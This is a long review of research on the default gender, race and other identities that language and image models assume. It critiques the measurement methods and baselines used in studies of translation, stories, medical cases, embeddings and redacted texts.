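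The models often defaulted to the masculine even when the sentence stated a gender. Manna and colleagues also used pairs of sentences that differed only in "he" and "she", and counted a pair as correct if the model got the job title right both times. Llama 2 got 13.1 per cent of pairs correct and TowerInstruct 36.7 per cent. Llama 2 never produced the feminine form of "mechanic". In an example from September 2025, ChatGPT translated "farmer" as the masculine *contadino* although the English sentence used "she", and "housekeeper" as the feminine *governante* although the sentence used "he".

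Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026), in *ConGA*, ran a similar test on more natural sentences. A linguist marked every person whose gender the English left open, then checked how the Italian translations handled them. Many of these people had no gender in the Italian either, because Italian often drops the pronoun. Where the translation did give a gender, TowerInstruct used the masculine 215 times and the feminine 35 times, while mBART, an older translation system, used the masculine 221 times and the feminine 29 times. TowerInstruct's rate was 86 per cent masculine, compared with about 75 per cent on Manna's job sentences, so a model's rate can differ between tests even within one language pair.

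In one of these translations, TowerInstruct used both masculine and feminine forms for the same person. The English sentence was "you're still dry, you're just being nice", and the model made "dry" feminine and "nice" masculine. It may sometimes give each word the gender that word usually takes, without first assuming that the person is a man or a woman.

Masculine forms in Italian translations also don't necessarily show that a model assumed the person was a man, because Italian writers traditionally use the masculine for a person whose gender they don't know, much as German writers use the ordinary word for "professor". Rescigno and colleagues decline to count the masculine as neutral, and some evidence supports them. Balestri cites experiments in which listeners pictured men on hearing a generic masculine, even when researchers had told them to take it generically. So the translations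 may mislead readers even if the model didn't assume a man. To say that the models are more male-centred than ordinary Italian, we would also need to know what human translators write for the same sentences.

### How the subject changes the default

In the animal stories, cats were far more likely than bears to be female. The gender of human characters varies in a similar way, and occupation accounts for much of the variation.

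In *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026) used the social histories of 958 patients at a French hospital, 52 per cent of them men. They reduced each history to a list of facts about work, family, smoking, drinking and so on. French marks gender in many nouns and adjectives, so they gave each occupation in both forms, such as *infirmier/infirmière* for a nurse. Nine models then guessed each patient's gender on a scale from 1 (female) to 7 (male), with 4 for "uncertain".

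Ngo and colleagues scored each model by the typical distance of its answers from 4, giving extra weight to large distances. The maximum possible score was 3. Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.25 towards male, and the larger Llama 3.3 70B scored 1.65. The two Qwen models stayed much closer to 4. Three models adapted for medicine leaned slightly further than the general models they were based on.

The guesses depended heavily on individual facts about the patient. In most models, the odds of a male guess were about 1.4 to 17.6 times as high for manual workers as for other patients. The odds of a female guess were about 1.6 to 8 times as high for the occupational group that covers clerical and service staff, and at least 5.8 times as high for students. Retirement, smoking and drinking made a male guess more likely. When nine university students tried the task on 100 of the patients, five relied on much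 the same stereotypes and four mostly stayed neutral.

These models were answering a direct question about gender, which may produce guesses they would never make in a story. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, for stories of about 200 words in ten languages. Each prompt gave a situation, such as going to a job interview, and specified one fact about the main character but left the rest open. Other models then read the roughly 650,000 stories and recorded the character's gender, age, income, religion and other attributes.

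When the prompt gave the character an administrative support job, the models tended to write a woman in all ten languages. When the prompt said the character was non-binary, all 23 models tended to give them a job in the arts. Larger and more capable models did no better than the others, so these findings probably apply to newer models too, but the test would have to be rerun to be sure.

The clearest example of a female default comes from medicine. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases in health care*, Zack and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write descriptions of patients with particular diseases. Women made up 97 per cent of its rheumatoid arthritis patients, compared with about 66 per cent of real ones. It also made too many patients Black when the disease was sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, and too many Asian when it was hepatitis B. All three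 diseases are more common in those groups in the United States, but the model exaggerated the difference. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the exact figures may not describe current models, but the pattern agrees with what Le Jeune and colleagues found in 2026. A model that simply defaulted to "White man" would have underrepresented these groups.

### Race in names and faces

Race is harder to infer from a text than gender because English pronouns don't indicate it and stories seldom mention it. Shieh and colleagues estimated it from characters' first names. They used the self-reported race of 27 million Florida voters to calculate what proportion of people with each name belonged to each racial group. About 75 per cent of the voters named Sarah were White, so each Sarah in a story counted as 0.75 of a White character, and the remaining 0.25 went to other groups. The White share of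 a set of stories is the average of these fractions over all the named characters.

On this measure, White characters made up 71.0 to 84.1 per cent of the cast, depending on the model and the type of story, compared with about 59 per cent of the US population. No other group exceeded 13.2 per cent. Middle Eastern and North African characters appeared at roughly a fifth of the expected rate in stories about work.

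The method can easily make a set of characters look more varied than it is. Suppose a model calls half its characters Sarah and the other half John, a name whose bearers are 88 per cent White. The method would estimate that 81 per cent of the characters are White and 19 per cent belong to other groups, even if every reader pictured a White person for every character. Names drawn at random from the voter file would give about 64 per cent White. The scale for judging a model's estimate therefore runs from about 64 per cent to somewhere in the eighties, and the models' results cover most of it. The name counts also indicate limited variety. In the neutral school stories, Sarah appeared 11,699 times, John 5,915 times and Maria, the most common Latina name, 550 times.

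There are other weaknesses. The voter file covers only Florida and has no separate category for Middle Eastern people or Pacific Islanders, so the researchers estimated those groups from lists of people on Wikipedia. The race of most people with a given name can also differ from the race readers infer from it, which is why Bertrand and Mullainathan dropped Maurice and Jerome from their résumés. Finally, every prompt used the word "American", which may itself be a racial cue. Balestri cites work showing that some models that link images with text associate American identity with whiteness.

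The method still found an effect too large for these flaws to explain. Shieh and colleagues also asked for stories with a stronger and a weaker character, such as a star student who helps a struggling one. Neither prompt stated a race. Maria was the struggling student 13,580 times and the star 364 times, while Sarah was the struggling student 5,939 times and the star 10,925 times. Juan was the struggling student 2,213 times and the star 12 times. Amari, a mostly Black name, was the struggling student twice and the star 1,251 times, but all of these came from one model, PaLM 2, which used the name repeatedly. The models often wrote about Latino people, mostly as people who needed help. If each story had included only one character, researchers would have concluded that these models rarely write about Latino people.

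Balestri's figure of about 96 per cent White comes from software that classified the faces in the pictures. It found no Black or Asian people among Gemini's 1,600 pictures, and 38 Black people and 6 Asian people among GPT Image 1.5's. Balestri also measured skin colour, after correcting for lighting and masking out eyes, lips and hair. On a ten-point scale from light to dark, Gemini's pictures of "a person" averaged about 5, more than 1.6 points darker than those from GPT Image 1.5. The racial labels showed almost none of this difference. Make-up may explain some of it, because Gemini drew mostly women and often gave them blush, which warms the measured colour. The models also had defaults for age. The average apparent age was 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT Image 1.5, and few of the people were children or elderly.

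All these prompts were in English. When Le Jeune and colleagues wrote theirs in Hindi and specified that the character was a native citizen, the models tended to produce South Asian characters, and in Italian they tended to produce European ones. Spanish and Portuguese stories were most often set in Latin America. The White default in English may therefore partly reflect where the models set the story, and a researcher who tests only in English can't separate a default race from a default setting.

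### What share would be right?

Researchers need a standard for an unbiased result before they can call any of these results biased. There are several reasonable standards, including abstention, which means not assigning a gender or race at all. The arthritis figures show that different standards can lead to very different conclusions.

| Yardstick | Right share of women | Verdict on GPT-4's 97% |
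|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 47 points too high |
| Real patients | About 66% | 31 points too high |
| Human writers | The share doctors use in their own teaching cases | Unknown until someone counts |
| Best guess about one patient | 100% | 3 points too low |
| Abstention | None, with sex left open | Wrong whenever the text gives a sex |

No model can satisfy all of these standards at once. A model that wrote women in 50 per cent of cases would meet the standard of an equal split but would under-represent women by 16 points compared with the clinic, where the figure is 66 per cent.

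The "best guess" row is less frivolous than it may seem. Suppose a model has to guess the sex of one arthritis patient. If it guesses "woman" with probability q, and a proportion r of real patients are women, it will be right with probability

qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)

If 66 per cent of patients are women (r = 0.66), a model that always guesses "woman" is right 66 per cent of the time, while a model that guesses "woman" in proportion to the real share is right only 55 per cent of the time. So a model that describes the typical patient in response to every request will write almost only about women, even though each description is defensible individually. A medical student who reads a hundred of these descriptions will wrongly conclude that men hardly ever get the disease.

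The size of the error also depends on which group is measured. Shieh and colleagues use a representation ratio, which is a group's share of the characters divided by its share of the population. For GPT-4's arthritis patients, the ratio is 97/66, or about 1.5, for women and 3/34, or about 0.09, for men, so women are moderately overrepresented while men are almost absent.

Each study's score depends on its choice of baseline. Ngo and colleagues measure how far a model's answer is from "uncertain", so any guess counts against the model, even a guess that a manual worker is male. A score based on accuracy could have rewarded that guess, because most manual workers are men. Shieh and colleagues use the US census, which suits stories about Americans but would suit a request from Lagos or Delhi much less well.

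Le Jeune and colleagues look for stereotypes by comparing a model's characters with each other, without outside statistics. Their measure, called lift, divides the share of women among characters with a given job by the share of women among all the characters being compared, and they keep associations with a lift of at least 2. This method can't detect a default that applies to every job. If a model made every character a man, no job would have a male lift above 1. It also can't give any job a female lift of 2 or more if women are more than half of the characters, because the share of women in a job can't exceed 100 per cent. The administrative jobs that passed the test must therefore come from sets of stories in which women were at most half of the characters.

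The purpose of the text is the best guide to which standard to use. Medical teaching cases should roughly match the real patients, perhaps with extra cases from groups that doctors tend to miss. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), models invent whole people, including their race and gender. If such people are meant to represent a population, they should match it. When a single sentence gives no information about gender, a translator can offer both forms. Talking animals in children's stories have no real population to match, so the options are to use equal shares of each gender, follow human habits or leave gender unstated. Human habits are a poor target because people write three male animals for every female one.

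### Can neutral wording make women disappear?

The yardsticks give the most conflicting results for the animal stories. Mistral Medium ranks second-best of the six models by abstention but worst by equal shares, since only 9 of its 4,200 stories had a female animal.

Finkley and colleagues argue that leaving animals ungendered itself does harm. They suggest that developers may have taught models to prefer neutral wording as a safe response to complaints about bias, and that the resulting stories have many ungendered animals, many male ones and almost no female ones. The researchers call this neutrality a "band-aid fix" that makes the output look careful while girls lose characters to identify with. In their survey comparison, the animals that models most often left ungendered were the ones people most readily made female. In the river stories, 88.6 per cent of the models' cats had no gender,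 compared with 52.7 per cent of people's cats, and for birds the figures were 98.7 and 64.2 per cent.

Finkley and colleagues welcome the use of "they" for non-binary people, but point out that the models hardly ever used that pronoun and wrote "it" instead. They would prefer training that spreads male, female, non-binary and ambiguous characters more evenly across stories.

A defender of neutral wording can reply that it removes far more male characters than female ones. The models made about 41 of every 100 animals male and 2 female. If they had given every animal a gender in the same proportions, about 95 would have been male and 5 female, so girls would have seen a few more female characters but more than twice as many male ones.

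The results for cats show that this calculation is a little too harsh. Across the six models, about 82 per cent of cats had no gender, but roughly 44 per cent of the rest were female. If the ungendered cats had followed the same split, there would have been some 1,200 more female characters, compared with 513 in the whole collection. Neutral wording therefore does reduce the number of female characters, mostly in stories about one or two animals. By the same split, however, it reduces the number of male cats even more. Whether this is harmful depends on whether the number of female characters matters more than the gap between female and male characters.

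Readers also assume a gender when a text doesn't state one. Publishers Weekly describes a 1987 study in which mothers reading aloud to their children called ungendered animals male 95 per cent of the time. One of the few exceptions was a duck with two ducklings, which became "Mrs. Duck". If parents still read this way, children will hear many of the models' neutral animals called male, which makes the defence of neutral wording much weaker.

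The evidence that female characters are scarce is stronger than the evidence that training for neutrality caused the shortage. If abstention crowded out female characters, the models that abstained most should have the lowest female share among the characters they did give a gender. OLMo 3 abstained most and had the highest female share, at 22 per cent, while Mistral Medium abstained second most and had the lowest, at 1 per cent. Six models are too few to establish a pattern in either direction. Comparing one model before and after the relevant training would give much better evidence. Manna and colleagues did this for translation, where the model had little room to abstain, and found that instruction training raised the share of feminine forms from 14.4 to 24.8 per cent.

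## Does a model's answer to a neutral prompt resemble its answer for one group?

A pronoun or noun ending can reveal a model's default in a story or translation, but most chatbot answers contain neither. An answer about the benefits of mutual funds, for example, is a few sentences on diversification and professional management. Researchers therefore compare the whole neutral answer with the answers to prompts that state a gender or race, and check which it resembles most.

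### Turning answers into vectors

The comparison relies on an embedding model, a program that converts a text into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Tan and Lee (2025), in *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, used vectors of 768 numbers and measured the cosine distance between a labelled answer, a, and the neutral answer, b:

C = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

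Here, a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. The distance is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

Suppose the hospital manager asks for career advice for Daniel, for Laura and for the applicant of unstated gender. Suppose also that each vector has only two numbers, one for how much the advice discusses pay and the other for how much it discusses family. If the neutral answer is (10, 2), Daniel's is (10, 3) and Laura's is (10, 5), the neutral answer is 0.004 from Daniel's and 0.035 from Laura's.

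The closeness of Daniel's answer to the neutral one does not show that the model assumed the applicant was a man. Daniel's advice discusses family more than the neutral advice does, so stating his gender changed something. If a placebo such as "lives at number 12" also produced (10, 3), this closeness would be no evidence about gender.

Cosine distance can also miss important differences between answers. "Offer $310,000" and "Offer $295,000" would probably have very similar vectors, even though the $15,000 gap is what matters in the salary example. Conversely, advice that opens with "As a woman in medicine" may be farther from the neutral answer even if every recommendation is the same. Tan and Lee acknowledge that the measure ignores the quality of an answer and can miss bias in wording rather than meaning, and that embedding models have their own biases.

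In their results, the average distance for a whole category of labels, such as race or religion, was between about 0.10 and 0.20. In one example, the speaker was labelled old and the listener young, and the speaker began the reply with "Honey" and refused to help. This reply was 0.62 from the unlabelled one, the largest distance for that pair of labels in the model used.

### Asking models to guess who wrote a question

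In *DAIQ* (2025, revised 2026), Panda, Patel and colleagues combined a similarity test with a more direct one. They filtered out questions with names, pronouns or culturally specific references, which left 212 about education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology, such as "How do tech startups secure funding?" They told 18 models to look for clues about the person asking, reason step by step, and choose a gender (male or female) and a race (White or Black). The revised version also asked about income, location and education.

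Their main measure is the response rate, which is the share of questions on which a model makes a guess:

RR = R / Q

Q is the number of questions and R is the number of guesses. A model that always abstains scores 0. Each answer also has its own rate, such as the number of "male" guesses divided by Q.

The models differed widely in how often they guessed a gender. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4.1 guessed on every question, while Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, guessed on only 3 per cent. In the revised version, GPT-5 made too few guesses to analyse. Larger Qwen models guessed less often than smaller ones, but Phi-4-mini's low rate suggests that training matters more than size. Panda and colleagues interpret it the same way.

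When models did guess, most leaned towards "male", and nearly all their guesses about race were "White". These patterns hardly changed with the sampling temperature. As the theory of markedness predicts, the models often gave no reason for "male", or called it statistically common, but tended to support "female" with a reason such as caregiving or an empathetic tone.

The lean towards men was not universal. Phi-3.5 guessed "female" more often in the first version. In the revised version, the three models used for the similarity test made these guesses:

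| Model | Male | Female | No guess | Male share of guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 157 | 53 | 2 | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 105 | 64 | 43 | 62% |
| Gemini Pro | 57 | 82 | 73 | 41% |

The figure for GPT-4.1 was 92 per cent in the first version of the study, which asked for two attributes instead of five. The wording of the request may therefore affect the size of the lean, although the two versions could also differ in other ways.

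These guesses are weak evidence about what models assume in ordinary use, because the prompt requires a guess and lists no "unknown" option. GPT-4.1 often wrote that a question contained no explicit clues and then chose a gender anyway. A model may be following instructions, and people who ask about mutual funds don't normally ask it to guess their gender. Five of the nine students in the French medical study by Ngo and colleagues relied on stereotypes even though they could answer "uncertain", whereas Panda and colleagues assume that a person would decline to guess.

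### Do the guesses carry over into the answers?

The second step of the study addresses this objection. Panda and colleagues had the three models in the table answer each question with no gender stated, as if for a man, and as if for a woman. They checked whether the neutral answer was closer to the answer for the gender the model had guessed. For example, if the model had guessed that a man asked about mutual funds, they checked whether its neutral answer was closer to its answer for a man than to its answer for a woman.

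| Model and guess | Distance to matching version | Distance to other version | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, male | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1, female | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Gemini Pro, male | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Gemini Pro, female | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, male | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, female | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.23 |

The matching version was nearer in all six rows, by 0.01 to 0.03, and every difference was statistically significant. The effect size is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences across questions. If the differences follow a bell curve, the matching version was nearer on about 69 per cent of questions at an effect size of 0.49 and about 59 per cent at 0.23, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Panda and colleagues conclude that models silently personalise their answers to a gender they have inferred.

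However, these numbers are implausibly large for cosine distances. Panda and colleagues cite the same embedding model that Tan and Lee used, and even the "Honey" reply was only 0.62 from its baseline. The answers in Panda and colleagues' own examples also overlap heavily. All three versions of the mutual funds answer discuss diversification, for instance, so a distance of more than 0.9 makes little sense. The figures look much more like similarities, for which 1 means identical. If so, the finding reverses, because the neutral answers would be slightly more similar to the version that did not match the guess. The written conclusion may still be right if the error is only in the table, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

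One of the effect sizes is also inconsistent with its significance test. With 57 questions, an effect size of 0.036 would give a p-value of about 0.8, but the table reports 0.007. An effect size of about 0.37 would match the reported p-value, so a misplaced decimal point is the most likely explanation.

Even if the neutral answer is closer to the version for the gender the model guesses, the question's topic could explain both the guess and the closeness. When someone asks how to care for an elderly parent, a model may guess "female" because most carers in its training data are women. Its neutral answer covers the usual advice for carers, and its answer for a woman is much the same. Its answer for a man might add that men are often reluctant to join support groups. The neutral answer would then be closer to the woman's version even if the model had assumed nothing about the person asking.

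A better test would use questions for which different models guess different genders, which Panda and colleagues report happens often. If one model guesses "male" and another "female", and each model's neutral answer is closer to its answer for the gender it guessed, the topic alone can't explain the resemblance.

### Telling models to abstain

Panda and colleagues also tested a remedy, telling the models not to rely on stereotypes, generalisations or vague language, and to answer "Unknown" if there were no clear clues. This almost eliminated guesses about gender and race. Most of the remaining guesses were about education, usually that the person was highly educated, and Claude 3.5 Haiku made more of them than the other models.

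The instruction both permits "Unknown" and discourages stereotyping, so the result doesn't show which part worked. A third prompt that only offered "Unknown" would test the first part alone. If that prompt also stopped the guessing, the forced choice would explain most of the original guesses.

The researchers measured the instruction's effect on the guesses, which may differ from its effect on ordinary answers. A model could reply "Unknown" when asked about gender and still give advice that suits men better, or it could guess "male" when asked but give everyone the same advice. The similarity test also can't check a model such as GPT-5 that rarely guesses, because the test needs a guess to compare with the model's answers. A researcher would have to compare its neutral answers directly with those for men and for women.

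### The "default persona"

Tan and Lee made that direct comparison without asking models to guess. They used GPT-4o to write 100 scenarios involving two people, Alex and Blake, in settings such as workplaces, schools and courts. In half, Blake had power over Alex, for example as a supervisor. GPT-4o mini and four small open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral 0.3) then replied to Alex as Blake. All five are now well behind the leading models.

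The neutral prompt described each person only by personality, for example calling Alex "ambitious and hard-working". The labelled versions also gave each person an attribute, such as Caucasian for Alex and Hispanic for Blake. The researchers tried every pairing of labels within a category, and each model wrote 11,200 replies. For each category, they recorded which pairing produced replies closest on average to the neutral ones.

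In their abstract, Tan and Lee describe a default persona of "middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born, Caucasian, atheistic males with centrist views". The detailed results for Blake, the role the model plays, are more mixed.

| Category | Labels tested | Nearest label for Blake | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 3 | Abled | 5 of 5 |
| Age | 3 | Middle-aged | 4 of 5 |
| Nationality | 3 | Native-born | 4 of 5 |
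| Religion | 5 | Atheist | 4 of 5 |
| Race | 5 | Caucasian | 3 of 5 |
| Politics | 3 | Centrist | 3 of 5 |
| Appearance | 3 | Average-looking | 3 of 5 |
| Gender | 4 | Male or female | 2 of 5 each |

Answers to the neutral prompt were closest to those for a male speaker in two models and a female speaker in two others, so the speaker has no consistent default gender. In all four of those models, the closest pairing made Alex, the person spoken to, a man, so the male default in the abstract fits only Alex. The main text lists the default as "Male or Female", but the abstract makes a stronger claim about gender than the results support.

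Some of the other results are also less impressive than they look, because one label always has to be nearest. If five models each chose at random among three labels, at least three of them would agree on a label 63 per cent of the time, so the result for "centrist" is unremarkable. The chance of all five models choosing "abled" at random is much lower, at about 0.4 per cent. For "Caucasian", the chance of at least three of the five choosing it is about 6 per cent. These figures still overstate the evidence, because they treat the models as independent, and models trained on similar text are not.

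The labels also differed from each other much less than from the neutral version. In GPT-4o mini, labelled replies were on average about 0.10 to 0.12 from the neutral ones, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 between pairings within a category. In Gemma 2, the average distance was 0.16 to 0.19 and the standard deviation was about 0.02. Most of the shift was therefore common to all the labels. It could be a mention effect or an ordinary response to changed wording, but we can't tell which without a placebo.

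*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* reports a similar pattern. When the researchers added the same kind of cue for a Black user and a White user, the two shifts from the unlabelled answers had a correlation of about 0.98. Chance error in the shared baseline would produce a correlation of only about 0.5. When the two labelled answers are this close together and the neutral answer is farther away, a very small difference decides which one the neutral answer is closer to.

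### An earlier study with placebos

Schäfer and colleagues had already included the missing control in 2024. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how offensive or polite a text was on a five-point scale, so the study didn't need embeddings. The texts came from a collection that includes ratings by 1,484 people whose gender, race, age, occupation and education are known. The study used 1,500 texts for offensiveness and 3,717 for politeness, each with three human ratings.

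The researchers wrote two neutral prompts. One only asked for a rating, and the other first told the model that it was "a person of any gender, any race, any age", with any occupation and education. The two prompts produced similar patterns when the model's ratings were compared with the human ratings. The labelled prompts specified all five attributes of a real rater. The placebo prompts specified height, zodiac sign, house number, favourite colour and something the person enjoyed.

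To look for a default, Schäfer and colleagues first checked whose ratings the models' neutral answers matched best. They found no significant difference between men and women on either task or in either model. The models' ratings were further from Black raters' than from White raters', by 0.19 to 0.22 points on offensiveness and 0.14 to 0.15 on politeness. This gap is the study's best evidence of a skew, but it is small. Together, the raters' recorded attributes explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in the distance between their ratings and the models'.

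Second, the researchers measured how far each label moved a model's rating from its neutral rating. The table shows the average size of this change in points, and the last row shows the range for the eight placebo heights.

| Detail in the prompt | GPT-4o, offensiveness | Claude, offensiveness | GPT-4o, politeness | Claude, politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Female | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
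| Non-binary | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Height (placebo) | 0.20–0.28 | 0.19–0.24 | 0.24–0.27 | 0.18–0.20 |

Whether the neutral answer is closer to the "male" or the "female" answer depends on the model and the task. It is closer to "male" in the first and last columns and to "female" in the middle two. Each labelled prompt also stated a race, age, occupation and education, and the real men and women in the sample could differ in those, so the "male" and "female" prompts are not matched pairs either.

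The placebos moved the ratings about as much as the demographic labels did, and usually more on offensiveness. Among the heights in the first column, 170 centimetres shifted the ratings least. Inferring the model's default from the nearest label would therefore mean that GPT-4o assumes a rater is 170 centimetres tall. Few people would take that conclusion seriously, although height is an imperfect placebo because it hints at gender.

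These averages measure the size of each move, not its direction, so random variation between runs increases all of them. Schäfer and colleagues ran each experiment only once. They argue that the demographic labels had more systematic effects than the placebos; for example, Claude's politeness ratings moved further from neutral as the stated age rose. But they conclude that neither model has a clear default persona.

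Their two methods also define a default differently. The models' neutral ratings were further from those of Black raters than from those of White raters. Yet telling the models they were Black moved their ratings about as much as telling them they were White, with differences of at most 0.04 points. A model's neutral ratings can be closer to one group's ratings even if naming that group still changes them. The model may also be bad at imitating the other group.

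### The nearest label may be the least informative one

Apart from gender, the default persona in Tan and Lee consists largely of traits people rarely mention. Hardly anyone introduces a colleague as "an abled person" or "an average-looking person", so adding these words to a prompt should do little to change a model's answer. Answers for "non-binary" and "transgender", by contrast, were usually among the furthest from the neutral version. "Male" and "female" are about equally common, which could explain why neither was consistently nearest.

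In information theory, a label that a reader expects with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information. If four out of five people who ask about a topic are women, the label "woman" carries 0.3 bits and "man" carries 2.3. A model that adapts its answers to labels will tend to change them more for the more surprising label. When a model predicts that a question came from a woman, "woman" is presumably the less surprising label. The pattern that Panda and colleagues describe could therefore arise even if the model wrote the neutral answer for someone of unknown gender.

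A label's distance from the neutral version depends on more than how rare the group is. Atheists are a minority in many countries, but "atheist" was the nearest religious label in four of the five models, while "Buddhist" was usually the furthest. Describing a supervisor as atheist gives a model little new to write about, whereas describing one as Buddhist may prompt it to mention mindfulness and compassion. A label can be near the neutral version because readers expect it or because it suggests no particular vocabulary, and in either case the model need not have assumed it.

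Even when a model leans towards one group, picking the nearest label exaggerates the lean. Suppose the neutral vector is a weighted average of the male and female vectors, with weight p on the male vector and 1 − p on the female. If the straight-line distance between those two vectors is D, the neutral vector is (1 − p)D from the male vector and pD from the female. With p = 0.6, these distances are 0.4D and 0.6D, so the nearest label is male every time, although the blend is only 60 per cent male.

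When asked about politics without being given an identity, GPT-4o answered much more like it did as a Democrat than as a Republican. In *Persona Setting Pitfall*, Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024) asked it how far it agreed with statements typical of each main US party, on a scale from −3 to +3. On the Democratic statements, it averaged 2.43 with no identity, 2.84 as a Democrat and −0.54 as a Republican. On the Republican statements, the averages were −1.53, −2.54 and 0.90. The neutral answers were therefore 0.4 to 1.0 points from the Democrat's and 2.4 to 3.0 points from the Republican's, a far bigger difference than any of the gender studies found.

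Dong and colleagues also tried "human" and "political independent" as identities, and both gave the same left-leaning pattern as no identity, so adding an identity doesn't by itself change the result. However, the party prompts also described the party's view of government, and without that description the differences between identities were much smaller. The result shows that GPT-4o's stated opinions are closer to a Democrat's, not that it assumes it is a Democrat.

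*CompAIssionate Other* (2026), a study of how models respond to people in distress, has a design that could help show whether a model assumes an identity by default or the label just adds little information. It adds a sentence of the form "I'm [identity]" before each post, leaves the rest unchanged, and includes a version with no added sentence. The identities include nine marginalised groups, four majority labels such as "White" and "straight", and two controls, "student" and "teacher". If "I'm White" changes the answer as much as "I'm a teacher" does, the answer for White users is no closer to the neutral answer than the one for teachers. If it changes the answer much less, a White default becomes more plausible, though "teacher" may also give the model more to comment on. The identities don't include "a man" or "a woman", so the same comparison for gender would need two more versions of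 each post.

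## Is a text with names and pronouns removed really neutral?

A text can reveal someone's gender or race without a name or pronoun. A degree from a women's college almost certainly indicates a woman, while a hobby, a medical specialty, an illness or a turn of phrase may only make a particular gender or race more likely. If a neutral version contains such cues, a model that treats "the applicant" as a man may be inferring gender from them rather than assuming it by default.

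### Biographies without names or pronouns

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, tested this on 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They trained three kinds of program to predict each person's occupation from the biography, leaving out the opening sentence because it named the job. They then deleted the person's first name and eleven words, such as "she", "his" and "Mrs", and repeated the test.

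With names and pronouns left in, the simplest program recognised 71 per cent of male surgeons as surgeons, but only 54.5 per cent of female ones. In general, the programs did worse on people whose gender was rare in their occupation. For the simplest program, the correlation between the share of women in an occupation and the gap between its recognition rates for women and men was 0.85. With names and pronouns removed, it was 0.74. The gaps shrank but followed the same pattern, and some remained large.

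De-Arteaga and colleagues then trained programs to predict gender from the scrubbed biographies. They used equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations, so that occupation alone could not help predict gender. One program was right 65.5 per cent of the time and another 68.2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The most predictive words were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". Deleting these words too could probably lower the figures. But many other words had weaker links with gender, and the researchers conclude that deleting them all would not be feasible. They compare the problem to blind orchestra auditions, where a curtain hides the players but the sound of their shoes can still reveal their gender.

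Researchers still use these biographies to test language models. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B labelled 30 per cent of the women in healthcare as nurses, but 2.8 per cent of the men. That gap isn't evidence of residual cues, because a larger share of the women may really be nurses. De-Arteaga and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing men and women who had the same job.

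### Evidence or default?

In the hourly-rate example, the mixture formula suggested that the model assumed a man five times out of six, which is odds of 5 to 1. If the model weighs evidence as a statistician would, those odds combine its default with whatever the biography gives away:

odds of a man after reading the text = default odds × L

L is how common the details in the text are among men, divided by how common they are among women. The 5-to-1 odds equal the model's default odds only if L is 1. If L is 2.5, the default odds are 2 to 1, and if L is 5, the model has no default lean.

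Whether the job should count as evidence depends on the research question. A researcher studying what a model assumes about emergency doctors should leave the job in and check every other detail that might suggest a gender or race, such as the swimming team.

### Illness and style

Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, tested whether nurses' notes on about 58,000 patients at two hospitals, in Boston and New York, revealed the patients' race even without explicit mentions of it. They removed words such as "Black", "African-American" and "Caucasian", then trained models to tell Black patients from White ones. Given notes on one patient of each race, the best model picked out the Black patient 83 per cent of the time in Boston and 78 per cent in New York.

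Some cues were illnesses, with sickle cell disease, asthma and high blood pressure suggesting a Black patient. Other cues reflected what nurses chose to write down. "Pale", "reddened" and "bruising" suggested a White patient, although nurses should record these signs for everyone. Among married women in Boston, notes mentioned a husband for 64 per cent of White patients and 50 per cent of Black patients. In one case, adding a sentence that called a patient's family "loving and caring" changed a model's prediction from Black to White. Deleting the 25 most revealing words for each race lowered the Boston figure for predicting race only to 73 per cent.

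Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess the patient's race from ten of the Boston notes. The physicians were right 54 per cent of the time and described about three quarters of their answers as complete guesses. The model would also have scored about 50 per cent on these notes, because Adam and colleagues had picked four that it got right, four that it got wrong and two on which it was unsure. This weakens the comparison behind their conclusion that models can detect race where human experts can't.

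Their simulation is better evidence that these cues matter. They invented a treatment that doctors gave to eligible White patients more often than to eligible Black ones, and trained a model on those decisions and the redacted notes. When the doctors' treatment rates for the two groups differed by 30 percentage points, the rates at which the model recommended treatment differed by nearly 10 points, even though no note stated the patient's race.

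Removing the name from a text that a model wrote about a named person may not make it neutral, because the wording can still carry a cue even when the facts are identical. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) combined each of 30 real job-seekers' profiles with 40 German and Turkish names and had five models write German résumés from them. They then removed the names, neutralised gendered job titles and trained a simple classifier on the remaining words. The classifier could still reliably tell résumés written for men's names from those written for women's, because the models had chosen differently among words that are themselves neutral, such as *Fachkraft* (skilled worker). Traces of ethnicity were much weaker.

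People's writing can contain similar traces. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) describes a test on letters for a medical residency programme in which every name and pronoun was changed to a female one. Models still identified the applicant's gender with 63 per cent accuracy, and with 60 per cent after the researchers removed the most revealing words. Accuracy can overstate a model's performance when one gender is more common, and the 63 per cent result was only 57 per cent on a measure that gives both genders equal weight.

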